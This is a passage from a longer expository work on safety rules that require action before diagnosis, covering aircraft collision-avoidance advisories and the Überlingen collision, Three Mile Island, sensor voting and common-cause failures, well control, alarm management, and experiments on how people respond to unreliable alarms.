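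This calculation is unreliable when aircraft approach each other slowly. Two aircraft a mile apart and closing at 36 knots appear to have 100 seconds left, but a small turn by either could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also has a fixed distance limit, which is 1.1 miles for a resolution advisory above 20,000 feet.

A newer system, ACAS Xa, does not use these time limits directly. According to the FAA, it treats the other aircraft's position and speed as uncertain, allows for what the other pilot might do, and looks up the penalty for each possible advisory in a precomputed table. Its designers have in effect built a decision-theory calculation into the equipment. Pilots respond to its advisories as they do to those from TCAS.

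In most altitude bands, the traffic advisory comes 10 to 15 seconds before the resolution advisory, so pilots have some time to check before the alarm that requires action. The usual response to a resolution advisory is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. Ignoring the time needed to build up speed, a pilot who has 15 seconds can move about 250 feet up or down if they start after 5 seconds, but only about 125 feet if they start after 10.

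### Why both pilots have to obey

When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units select opposite directions. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, one unit usually identifies the threat slightly earlier. It selects a direction, say up, and transmits a message that rules out an upward advisory in the other aircraft. The second unit then selects down. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses. The units repeat their messages at least once a second until the advisory ends.

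If both pilots obey their advisories, one climbs at 25 feet a second while the other descends at the same rate, so the vertical gap grows by 50 feet a second. If one obeys and the other stays level, it grows by 25 feet a second. If one obeys and the other flies against the advisory at the same rate, both aircraft move in the same direction and the gap does not grow. How much each pilot's manoeuvre helps depends on what the other pilot does, and neither can see the other's advisory.

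A controller cannot see it either, unless the controller's centre has equipment to display it. The controller also works from older and less precise data than TCAS does. EUROCONTROL (2002) noted that radar displays updated every 4 to 10 seconds, gave height in steps of 100 feet, and could lag a manoeuvring aircraft's height by as much as 500 feet. TCAS interrogates nearby aircraft every second and can receive their height in steps of 25 feet. A controller who sees two aircraft converging may therefore give an instruction that seems sensible but sends one of them into the other's escape path.

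### The Überlingen collision

This happened over southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev 154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet and controlled from Zurich, where one controller was working two positions while his colleague rested. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

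| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | A traffic advisory sounds in both aircraft |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev receives a "climb" advisory just as its pilot pushes the nose down. The Boeing receives "descend" |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the "climb" advisory. The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
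| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | The Boeing receives "increase descent" |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent. The controller does not take in the message |
| 8 | The Tupolev receives "increase climb", and the copilot points it out again |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. He switched off the autopilot about two seconds after receiving his advisory and followed it. The aircraft descended more than 1,100 feet together, and all 71 people died.

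Looking outside did not help the Tupolev's crew. They had been discussing the other aircraft on their display for over a minute and a half before the first resolution advisory, and the commander had said it was in sight. The controller then told them the traffic was to their right, at two o'clock, but the copilot could see it on the left. Soon afterwards the navigator said it would pass beneath them.

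The crew did not hesitate over whether the danger was real, either. They had two urgent instructions and obeyed the one that came first. BFU found that their decision took no account of the advisory the other aircraft had very probably received at the same moment. But it also listed the rules among the causes, because the international regulations, and the national rules and operating manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. A rule that requires action first does little good if a crew can receive two incompatible instructions and no one has established which takes priority.

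Other alarms had failed to reach anyone who could act on them. A conflict alarm alerted a controller in Karlsruhe 128 seconds before the collision, but he could not reach Zurich by telephone. An audible alarm sounded in the Zurich control room with 32 seconds left, but nobody noticed it. The controller there did not know that the visual alarm was out of action during maintenance.

Less than two months later, ICAO (2002), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, wrote to its member states asking them to make sure that their rules and their airlines' manuals required pilots to follow resolution advisories and never to manoeuvre against one, even on a controller's instruction. ICAO's reasons, given in a conference paper the following year, were that the controller may not know that the advisory exists and that the two aircraft's advisories are designed to complement each other.

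In October 2002 BFU recommended making this an international requirement. In March 2003 ICAO's Council adopted an amendment, applicable from that November, that added collision avoidance procedures and training to the required contents of airlines' operations manuals (ICAO, 2003). Under the accompanying flight procedures, pilots were to respond immediately as indicated unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aeroplane. In its final report, in May 2004, BFU still asked for rules that were "uniform, clear and unambiguous".

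UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British regulator's copy of the current European rule, explicitly requires pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, and not to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once the pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of conflict. This restriction still depends on a busy crew making a radio call. BFU wanted equipment to send advisories to controllers automatically. Some countries now have such equipment, but EUROCONTROL notes that ICAO has published no provisions for its use.

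### Warnings about the ground and the wings

A terrain warning system sounds "Pull up" when the aircraft is dangerously close to the ground or, on newer equipment, when a stored map shows high ground ahead. Boeing and Airbus tell crews to disconnect the autopilot, apply full thrust, level the wings and raise the nose at once. Airbus explicitly tells pilots flying at night or in cloud not to delay while they diagnose the warning.

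In daylight, a crew that can clearly see the terrain may treat a terrain warning as a caution. Boeing's version of the rule requires the crew to have confirmed visually, before the warning sounds, that there is no hazard, so the check doesn't delay the escape. Visual checks are also more reliable for terrain than for other aircraft. Terrain doesn't move, and pilots are unlikely to misidentify it in clear daylight, but they may be watching the wrong aircraft, and the right one may be about to change course.

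A stall warning means the wings are meeting the air at nearly too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots first lower the nose until the warning stops, then level the wings and adjust thrust, and finally recover any lost height. They act before checking whether the sensor is faulty because, if the warning is real, the aircraft may soon become much harder to recover.

Lowering the nose, the usual response to a stall warning, is a poor default just after lift-off because the aircraft has no height to lose. It would be dangerous if the warning were false, and a damaged sensor can trigger a false warning. Airbus therefore has a separate procedure for this moment that is tolerable whether the warning is true or false. The crew applies full thrust, levels the wings and holds a moderate nose-up attitude, which keeps the aircraft climbing if the warning is false and gives it speed if the warning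 is true.

Several of these warnings can sound at once, so the rules also rank them. Stall, windshear and terrain warnings take precedence over a resolution advisory, and the equipment enforces part of this order. According to EUROCONTROL, a terrain or windshear warning cancels any resolution advisory in progress and blocks new ones until 10 seconds after the warning ends, so a crew pulling up from a mountain will not hear "Descend, descend".

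### Warnings that allow more time

Cabin-altitude warnings sound when the cabin pressure falls to roughly that of the outside air at 10,000 feet. Before looking at the pressurisation controls, the pilots put on their oxygen masks and check that they can talk to each other. If they cannot restore the pressure, they make an emergency descent, usually to 10,000 feet or the lowest safe height above that.

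The order matters because lack of oxygen impairs the person doing the diagnosis. After a sudden loss of pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot without a mask may have only 30 to 60 seconds of useful consciousness, and may feel well while making bad decisions. Putting on a mask takes little effort, and the pilot can remove it if the warning was false. An emergency descent is more disruptive, so the crew tries the controls first. The procedure is therefore a graded response in which only the first step comes before diagnosis.

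Crews respond to smoke while they are still diagnosing it. Under an industry checklist template that the Flight Safety Foundation published in 2005, crews should expect to divert as soon as smoke appears. They put on masks and goggles if needed, and put out the source if it is obvious and easy to extinguish. Otherwise they turn towards the nearest suitable airport and continue the checklist on the way, switching off likely electrical sources. If the situation becomes unmanageable, they should consider landing immediately, even away from an airport.

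A fire can spread unseen behind panels, and finding it may take longer than the crew has. Turning towards an airport lets the crew land early if they need to. If the smoke turns out to have come from an oven, they can usually resume the flight, having lost some time and fuel. Landing is a larger commitment, particularly on a short runway or in bad weather. Starting the diversion early lets the crew put off the decision to land without delaying their arrival at the runway.

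### The rejected take-off

During take-off, the safer default changes within seconds from stopping to continuing. Before each flight, the crew calculates a decision speed, V1, which is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still halt within the distance available. V1 must also be high enough for the aircraft to take off safely if an engine fails just before that speed. The pilot must take the first action to stop, such as applying the brakes, by V1, and so must decide slightly earlier.

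Manufacturers divide the takeoff run before V1 into two parts. At low speed, below 80 knots in Boeing's procedures and 100 in Airbus's, crews stop for a wide range of faults, including minor cautions. Between that speed and V1, they stop only for serious problems such as an engine fire, an engine failure, or a strong reason to think that the aircraft will not fly. After V1, they continue the takeoff. If V1 lies between 120 and 145 knots, an engine fire warning may therefore require the crew to stop at 120 knots but to take off at 145.

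Stopping does more harm at the higher speed, even if the warning's predictive value is the same at both speeds. The energy the brakes must absorb grows with the square of speed, so a stop from 140 knots involves about three times as much as one from 80. Less runway is also left at the higher speed, and after V1 the aircraft may run off the end, whether or not the fire is real. In the terms of the action threshold, *c* has risen steeply, and so has *a*, the harm that the action does even when the alarm is true.

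Pilots who continue a takeoff after an engine fire warning concentrate on flying until the aircraft reaches a safe height, commonly at least 400 feet. They then identify the affected engine and work through the fire procedure. There is very little time to check the warning before V1, the latest speed at which they can begin to reject the takeoff. An airliner gaining 4 knots a second takes only 10 seconds to go from 100 knots to a V1 of 140 knots, and a captain who spends those seconds investigating will be committed to taking off. Crews therefore agree before departure what they will stop for.

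### What makes the rules workable

These rules require one familiar action rather than a fresh judgement. The FAA recommends practising responses to every type of resolution advisory in recurrent training. The movement is also small, with a suggested first pitch change of 2 degrees at a typical cruising speed of Mach 0.80.

Obeying a false advisory usually causes little disruption too. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, a reference page, says that advisories aim for 300 to 700 feet of vertical separation, less than controllers normally provide. The crew returns to its assigned height as soon as the conflict is over. The disruption may be greater on an approach. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, a summary for airlines, says that crews told to climb when configured for landing should abandon the landing and go around.

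The disruption stays small only if everyone follows the rule. In one encounter in EUROCONTROL's 2002 bulletin, a Boeing 737 followed a controller's instruction to descend despite its "climb" advisory. The other aircraft, an ATR 72, was correctly descending and had to descend further to stay clear. That brought it into conflict with a third aircraft 2,000 feet below the ATR's original level. EUROCONTROL calculated that the first two aircraft would have passed 600 feet apart if each had moved 300 feet as advised.

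The FAA says pilots might also hesitate because they fear punishment for leaving their assigned altitude. It says it will not take enforcement action solely because of a collision avoidance event if the equipment was working and the crew was trained and had been following its clearance beforehand. This removes a personal risk to the pilot that is unrelated to the safety of the flight.

People with more time and better data then diagnose the alarm. IATA and EUROCONTROL ask airlines to analyse reported events, give crews feedback and monitor recorded flight data. ICAO's technical standard classes an advisory above 10,000 feet as a nuisance unless, without TCAS, the aircraft would have come within 2 nautical miles horizontally and 750 feet vertically at the same moment. EUROCONTROL considers it impossible to judge during the event whether an advisory is a nuisance. In its collision avoidance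 guidance, the FAA calls "nuisance alert" a misnomer for an unwanted resolution advisory.

### The case for pilot discretion

Pilots sometimes have information that the equipment lacks, and the equipment can be wrong. Kuchar (2006), in *Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACAS Modified Tau Calculation*, described encounters in which aircraft were already close and converging slowly. The collision-avoidance logic then in use could advise too early or too late, choose the wrong direction or fail to reverse, and so cause a near-collision that might not have happened otherwise. Under an absolute duty to obey, every pilot in such an encounter would have had to follow the advice, even when the design flaw made it wrong.

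No current rule is absolute. ICAO makes an exception for manoeuvres that would endanger the aircraft, such as a climb that would cause a stall. Malaysia's aviation authority, CAAM, follows ICAO in requiring crews to follow the advisory while preserving the commander's authority to choose the best way to avert a collision. Unlike European guidance, the FAA's also allows a US crew to decline to manoeuvre if it has definitely seen the aircraft that caused the advisory and can ensure separation. The crew must have "no doubt" that this is the right aircraft and that it poses no hazard.

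EUROCONTROL rejects even this exception, arguing that a pilot has little chance of confirming in time which aircraft set off the advisory. Its 2002 bulletin describes a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 that a controller had mistakenly cleared to the same height. The 747's pilot could see the DC-10, ignored a "climb" advisory and continued descending. His airline's procedures at the time put visual avoidance ahead of TCAS. The DC-10 was also descending, as advised. The 747 passed about 10 metres beneath it after a last-second manoeuvre that injured passengers and cabin crew.

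EUROCONTROL chose its cases to persuade pilots to comply, so those cases cannot show how often pilots are right to use discretion. A pilot who correctly ignores an unnecessary advisory is unlikely to appear in a safety bulletin. But the argument from coordination does not depend on that frequency. A pilot who disregards a terrain warning in clear daylight changes only his own aircraft's path, while one who disregards a coordinated resolution advisory also undermines the other crew's escape. EUROCONTROL warns that the result can be more dangerous than if his aircraft had carried no TCAS. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reported that compliance with resolution advisories in European airspace was low.

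A pilot's choice of how strongly to follow an advisory is easier to defend than a choice of which direction to go. The bulletin compares two Boeing 737s that each received a "climb" advisory at their maximum certified height. One pilot decided that he could not climb and descended instead, towards an aircraft that was correctly descending. The other pilot tried to climb and gained only about 100 feet, well short of the normal response, but this added to the separation that the conflicting aircraft was creating.

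## Nuclear, process-plant and drilling rules

The worst accident in US commercial nuclear power began on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island (TMI), Pennsylvania, with a fault that the plant's designers had planned for. The operators had far longer to diagnose it than a pilot has after a collision advisory, but they reached a wrong diagnosis within five minutes and acted on it for two hours.

### Three Mile Island

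Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The steam generators remove heat from the reactor's cooling water, so this water grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let some of the water out, and within seconds the reactor shut itself down. The shutdown stopped fission, but radioactive decay in the fuel kept producing heat, so the core still needed cooling.

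The relief valve stuck open when it should have closed, 13 seconds into the accident, and cooling water escaped through it for over two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at TMI, a light on the control panel showed only that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

No instrument showed how much water was in the reactor vessel. The operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that holds water with steam above it. Steam bubbles forming in the reactor pushed water into this tank, so its level rose while the reactor was losing water.

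Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator stopped one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He believed the system was about to fill completely with water. His training had taught him to prevent this because it makes pressure hard to control and can damage equipment. The crew misread other signs too.

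| Sign | Cause | What the crew made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressurizer level high, pressure low | Steam forming in the reactor | Too much water in the system |
| Hot drain pipe below the relief valve | Water and steam escaping through the valve | A familiar small leak, and heat left over from the valve's brief opening |
| Water in the building's sump | Overflow from the tank that the valve drained into | Water of unknown origin, so they stopped pumping it out |
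| Coolant pumps shaking | Steam passing through the pumps with the water | A danger to the pumps, so they switched them off |

One procedure told operators to close a backup valve when the drain pipe reached 130°F. This was an act-first rule, and following it would have stopped the leak. But the relief valve or one near it had been leaking slightly before the accident, and the shift supervisor remembered normal readings of just over 200°F. Operators are unlikely to obey a rule whose trigger they see every day when nothing is wrong.

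The crew closed the backup valve at 6:22 a.m. Witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was, and one operator once testified that they closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. They took nearly another hour to restore the emergency flow. By then as much as two-thirds of the core had been uncovered. Part of the core melted, but the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the radioactive releases as small, with no detectable health effects.

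The commission found that the accident would have been little more than a minor inconvenience if the crew had left the emergency pumps running, which would have required no diagnosis. The operators were following a rule about the pressurizer rather than substituting their own judgement for the rules. Its writers had not foreseen an accident in which a high level coincided with a shortage of water.

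### From events to symptoms

Before the accident, plants organised their emergency procedures by event. Operators had to identify the event, such as a broken pipe or a lost water supply, and then turn to the procedure for it. Lochbaum (2016) adds in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that even a correct diagnosis was of limited help if the equipment named in the procedure wasn't working.

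The procedures that replaced them start from symptoms. Operators check a short list of vital functions: whether the reactor is shut down, whether the core is covered and cool, whether heat is being removed from it, and whether pressure is within limits. They restore whichever function is failing and look for the cause later. A crew using such a procedure at Three Mile Island would have compared the water's temperature with its pressure, seen that it was at its boiling point, and kept adding water regardless of whether a pipe had burst or a valve had stuck open.

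*Task HF4*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the aim as letting operators control an upset without first diagnosing the event that started it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes the same aim, but in its account, operators still follow a fixed series of questions to select the right procedure. They therefore still diagnose the state of the plant, though they no longer have to explain how it came about.

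The NRC issued its first instructions four days after the accident and replaced them four days later with the fuller *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979). The bulletin barred operators from overriding automatic safety actions or relying on pressurizer level alone. If low pressure had started the emergency pumps, operators could stop them only after other pumps had taken over and conditions had been stable for 20 minutes, or after the emergency pumps had run for 20 minutes and the water was at least 50°F below boiling point. They had to restart the pumps if the water later came within 50°F of boiling.

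Emergency cooling can crack a hot steel vessel by exposing it to cold water at high pressure. NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), for Westinghouse reactors, therefore limited how long the pumps could run once the water was well below boiling point.

### A rule that had to be reversed

The bulletin of 5 April also told operators to keep at least one coolant pump running in each loop, because the core damage had followed the shutdown of the last pumps. In July, NRC's *Bulletins 79-05C & 79-06C* (1979) instead required operators to stop all the coolant pumps immediately if the reactor had shut down and low pressure had started the emergency pumps.

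New calculations had shown that, for some small leaks, running the coolant pumps forces more water out through the break. If the pumps stop late, less water remains to cover the core. Stopping them before much steam had formed was therefore safer.

The new trigger covered too many events. By March 1980, some plants had stopped their pumps during events that were not leaks, according to an advisory committee's letter published by the NRC (1980). The NRC withdrew the July rule in *Resolution of TMI Action Item II.k.3.5, "Automatic Trip of Reactor Coolant Pumps"* (1983). It noted that other upsets were much more probable than a small leak, and that losing the pumps in those upsets made the operators' work harder and errors more likely. Each plant was to find settings at which operators would stop the pumps for the dangerous leaks but not for the common upsets.

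Part of the trouble was the trigger's low predictive value, but the experts were also unsure what the action would do. In 1983 their computer models still gave conflicting results on whether some small leaks required operators to stop the pumps. A rule can require action before diagnosis only if somebody has already established that the action is safe across the likely causes.

### What the procedures leave to judgement

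*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* warned that different accidents can produce similar symptoms, which may make the diagnosis ambiguous and the response ineffective.

*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) covers 38 cases, across four scenarios, in which crews at two plants faced difficult emergencies in training simulators. Every scenario included something that the procedures did not fully cover, and in each one at least one crew (about 10%) had difficulty finding the source of the problem and dealing with it.

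In two scenarios, the plant lost its normal means of removing heat while a relief valve leaked, as at Three Mile Island. The crews were deliberately cooling the plant, which also lowers pressure, so they had to work out whether cooling alone explained the falling pressure. Two crews initially decided that it did and chose not to start emergency injection, despite the leak. Elsewhere, crews that had just restored the water supply returned to a procedure with steps that would have cut it off again. Most noticed and skipped those steps.

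One procedure allowed crews to start a safety system at their discretion if conditions "degraded". Most crews did not realise they had this choice and waited until conditions met a more explicit criterion. Vague permission to act early may therefore have little effect on what operators do.

Roth and colleagues deliberately chose hard scenarios, so their results show that such gaps exist but not how often operators encounter them in practice. The overall benefit of the new procedures is also uncertain. NRC's *Task I.C* estimated that better procedures of all kinds would reduce core melts at one type of reactor from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000 reactor-years, but analysts simply assumed that human error would fall by 30%.

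Procedures also go out of date. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, NRC inspectors found that only 47% of US plants had controls requiring them to keep their severe-accident guidelines current. Lochbaum describes one plant whose guidelines called for operators to switch on hydrogen-removal equipment that the owner had stopped maintaining and planned to take out.

### Automatic shutdown and voting

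In an automatic shutdown system, a sensor measures a quantity such as pressure, a logic unit compares the reading with a limit, and a valve or switch stops the process if the reading passes that limit. At Three Mile Island, such a system shut down the reactor 8 seconds after the first pump stopped, before anyone could have diagnosed the problem.

With a single sensor, the designer faces a trade-off between misses and false alarms. More sensors allow "voting". In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either sensor can shut down the plant, while a two-out-of-three arrangement requires at least two sensors to agree.

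Suppose each sensor develops hidden faults at a rate λ. These faults would stop it from detecting danger, and technicians find and repair them only at tests, a time *T* apart. Each sensor also sends false shutdown signals at a rate *s*, and the repair after each one takes a time *R*. The standard approximations below hold when λ*T* and *sR* are small and the sensors fail independently. The examples use λ = 0.02 a year, *T* = 1 year, *s* = 0.1 a year and *R* = 0.01 years (about three and a half days).

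| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Example | Rate of spurious trips | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λ*T*/2 | 1 in 100 | *s* | One in 10 years |
| One-out-of-two | (λ*T*)²/3 | 1 in 7,500 | 2*s* | One in 5 years |
| Two-out-of-three | (λ*T*)² | 1 in 2,500 | 6*s*²*R* | One in about 1,700 years |

A single sensor has a probability of about λ*T* of failing between tests and, if it fails, stays failed for half the interval on average, so its average probability of being in a failed state is λ*T*/2. A one-out-of-two system fails to detect the danger only if both sensors have failed. The probability of this grows with the square of the time since the last test and averages (λ*T*)²/3 over the interval. A two-out-of-three system fails if any two sensors have failed, and there are three possible pairs, so its probability of failure is three times as high.

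Either sensor in a one-out-of-two system can stop the plant by itself, so the spurious-trip rate is double that of a single sensor. A two-out-of-three system trips spuriously when one of its three sensors sends a false signal, at a combined rate of 3*s*, and one of the other two does the same before technicians finish the repair, with a probability of about 2*sR*. Multiplying these gives a spurious-trip rate of about 6*s*²*R*. In the example, two-out-of-three voting produces fewer spurious trips and fewer misses than a single sensor, although it misses three times as often as one-out-of-two voting.

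Requiring two different measurements to agree can be dangerous. At some Westinghouse reactors, emergency injection started automatically only if pressurizer pressure and pressurizer level were both low. In a leak like the one at Three Mile Island, pressure falls but the level rises, so the second signal might never come. The NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 79-06A (Revision No. 1)* (1979) told these plants to set the level signal permanently to "low", so that low pressure alone would start injection.

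### Shared causes of failure

The formulas above assume that sensors fail independently. But the same technician may miscalibrate them all, or the same dirt may block the pipes connecting them to the process. Engineers often allow for this with a fraction β, the share of each sensor's failures that affect all the sensors at once. They add βλ*T*/2 to the probability of failure on demand and β*s* to the rate of spurious trips, and multiply λ and *s* by 1 − β in the original formulas.

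If β is 10% for both kinds of failure, the example changes as follows.

| Arrangement | Failure on demand, independent | With shared causes | Spurious trips, independent | With shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | One in 10 years | One in 10 years |
| One-out-of-two | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 900 | One in 5 years | One in 5.3 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 760 | One in about 1,700 years | One in 95 years |

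When shared causes are included, a second sensor makes a failure on demand 9 times rarer, compared with 75 times if the sensors failed independently. Adding more sensors of the same kind cannot bring the probability below 1 in 1,000, because shared causes alone produce that many failures. Halving β, the fraction of failures that come from shared causes, would reduce the probability more than adding a tenth sensor. Designers can lower β by using sensors that work on different principles and having different people test them on different days. The same reasoning applies to AI monitors that share weaknesses.

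The backup water supply at Three Mile Island had two separate lines, but closed valves blocked both for the first eight minutes of the accident. Investigators never established why the valves were closed, but one likely explanation is that workers had closed them for a test two days earlier and never reopened them. Different kinds of instruments can also fail together. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a level gauge showed a tower emptying while it was overfilling, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. *When Good Alarms Go Bad* (2015), a review of such accidents by the consultancy exida, notes that staff had started the unit despite reports of faulty instruments. Poor maintenance can therefore cause instruments to fail together even when they have little else in common.

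### Shutting in a well

Drillers fill an oil or gas well with a heavy fluid called mud, whose pressure holds back the fluids in the surrounding rock. If the pressure in the rock is higher, those fluids flow into the well, which drillers call a kick. The crew can't see a kick happen, but they may notice more mud coming out of the well than going in, or a rising level in the mud tanks.

The usual rule is to shut in the well before finding the cause. The crew lifts the drill bit off the bottom, stops the pumps and closes the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves at the top of the well. They then read the pressures to work out the pressure in the rock and how heavy the new mud must be. Closing the well stops the flow and makes diagnosis easier, because the pressures settle only after it is closed.

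Delay can be very harmful because a kick tends to accelerate. The incoming fluid is lighter than mud, so it reduces the pressure that was holding back the rest. Gas also expands as it rises. At constant temperature, gas that entered at 5,000 pounds per square inch would take up about ten times as much space once its pressure fell to 500.

Drillers disagree about whether to do a flow check before shutting in the well. In a flow check, the crew stops the pumps and watches for several minutes to see whether the well keeps flowing. People who favour the check point out that many warning signs have harmless causes, such as crew moving mud between tanks or waves rocking a floating rig. Shutting in also carries risks, since pipe that stays still can get stuck and trapped pressure can fracture weak rock.

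The main argument against the check is that the kick grows during it. If fluid enters at two barrels a minute, a ten-minute check lets in another 20 barrels, which the crew will have to remove safely. Stopping the pumps also takes away the extra pressure that moving mud exerts at the bottom of the well, so an open well may flow faster during the check. The result can also mislead, because some rock absorbs mud while the pumps are running and releases it when they stop, which looks like a kick until the flow dies away.

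A common compromise is to shut in the well at once on a strong sign, such as an unexplained rise in the tank level, and to check the flow on a weak one, such as the bit suddenly drilling faster. This only works if companies specify in advance which signs are strong. They also need a different rule for gas near the surface, because shutting in the well there might fracture the surrounding rock and let gas escape beneath the rig. Crews generally pipe this gas away from the rig instead.

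### Alarms that require a response

Reactor protection systems and well-control rules cover a few serious dangers. A refinery or chemical plant may have thousands of alarms, most of them for lesser problems. Three documents deal with managing these alarms: the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users.

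Under ISA-18.2, as exida explains, an alarm alerts an operator to a malfunction or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. In a process called rationalisation, a team of engineers and operators reviews each proposed alarm and writes down its likely cause, the consequence of doing nothing, the action to take and the time available. If there is nothing for the operator to do, the signal is not an alarm and the team should remove it, although the plant can still record the information. For example, operators who have just switched off a pump don't need an alarm when it stops.

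Much of the diagnosis thus takes place at a desk, before the alarm sounds. Rationalisation requires someone to compare the time a check takes with the time available. If an operator couldn't respond in time, the team has a good reason to automate the response. Rationalisation doesn't by itself produce act-first rules, however, because the written action may be to check another instrument.

Removing useless alarms also makes the others easier to notice. At Three Mile Island, about 100 alarms sounded within minutes, and one operator later said, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." During a 1994 accident at a refinery near Milford Haven, Wales, operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes and did not respond to the critical one. EEMUA 191 suggests that operators can manage about ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

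The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) says that suppressing low-priority alarms during such a flood would cut the number of alarms by about 80%, if the priorities are right. At Milford Haven, operators would still have faced an alarm every 12 seconds. The review team can also wrongly remove a needed alarm, which exida lists among the ways alarms fail.

Safety analysts typically assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm 1 time in 10. AIChE says this figure applies only when the action is simple, the instructions are clear and the indications are reliable, and suggests that the failure rate in a poor system could easily approach 50%. The single automatic sensor in the example above failed 1 time in 100, but a complete shutdown system would fail more often because its logic and valves can also fail.

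### The harm from needless shutdowns

A needless shutdown can be expensive. A 1,000-megawatt power station that sells electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million in sales each day it is idle. A chemical plant may also have to discard half-finished material.

Shutdowns can also be dangerous. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, so each shutdown relies on pumps and valves that might fail. The relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck while the plant was responding correctly to a fairly ordinary fault. A plant that stops also has to start again, and start-ups are unusual and hazardous. The Texas City explosion, which killed 15 people, happened during a start-up, though it followed planned maintenance rather than a spurious trip.

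Designers can weigh these harms as in the voting example. Suppose a dangerous condition arises once every 10 years, and any failure to shut down when it arises causes an accident. Over 100,000 years of operation, with the shared causes included, the three arrangements would perform as follows.

| Arrangement | Accidents | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 10,000 |
| One-out-of-two | 11 | 19,000 |
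| Two-out-of-three | 13 | 1,050 |

Choosing one-out-of-two over two-out-of-three prevents about 2 accidents and causes about 18,000 more spurious trips. Leaving aside the price of the third sensor, one-out-of-two is the better choice only if an accident is more than about 8,300 times as harmful as a spurious trip. This ratio corresponds to the action threshold for a single alarm. Even if only accidents count, one-out-of-two would cause more of them than it prevented if more than 1 in 8,300 spurious trips led to an equally serious accident.

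It is still not safe to keep a plant running while operators look for a fault. At Milford Haven, operators had to shut down one unit after a lightning strike and fire while keeping another running. A valve in the running unit stayed closed although the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up until a pipe on the flare system ruptured and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded. Shutting down the second unit as well would have reduced production, but the operators might not have had to find a stuck valve during an alarm flood.

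Protective action can be smaller than shutting down the whole plant. The operators at Three Mile Island could have closed the backup valve in the first minute and reopened it if the relief valve proved sound. That step was so easy to take and reverse that they would have needed very little confidence in the temperature reading to justify it.

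## Experiments on people who receive unreliable alarms

The operators at Three Mile Island disregarded a temperature limit because the readings exceeded it every day. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied this kind of reaction by giving people alarms that are wrong a known share of the time and recording what they do. Most of these experiments let participants choose how to respond, so they show how people behave without a required response.

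### False alarms and lost credibility

In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called it off, and later threatened them again. Their fear, measured partly by heart rate, was lower the second time. The volunteers could do nothing to protect themselves, so this is evidence that a false alarm weakens belief in the next one, but only indirect evidence of how people act.

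In *System operator response to warnings of danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) timed how quickly participants left another task to answer a warning. According to Manzey and colleagues, people mostly answered at once when 39% or more of the warnings were true, but became much slower when only 25% were. False alarms could therefore outnumber true ones without slowing people down much. The point at which people slow down probably depends on what they lose by interrupting their other work, so the 39% figure is unlikely to hold in other settings.

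### Answering as often as alarms are true

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted students' work on a computer task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Most students answered roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true, which psychologists call probability matching. Just under 10% instead answered every alarm when 75% were true or none when 25% were.

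Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they are true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them makes the right choice 75% of the time, while a person who answers a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Matching is still a poor strategy when ignoring a true alarm and answering a false one do unequal harm, because every alarm deserves a response if the predictive value is above the action threshold, and none does if it is below.

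A group's average can also look like matching when few of its members are doing it. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments, with 256 students in total, in which participants operated a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals by working out subtractions while a monitor inspected containers of the finished product, showing a red light for a bad one and a green light for a good one. The monitor always caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The experimenters varied the share of bad containers between groups so that alarms were true 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

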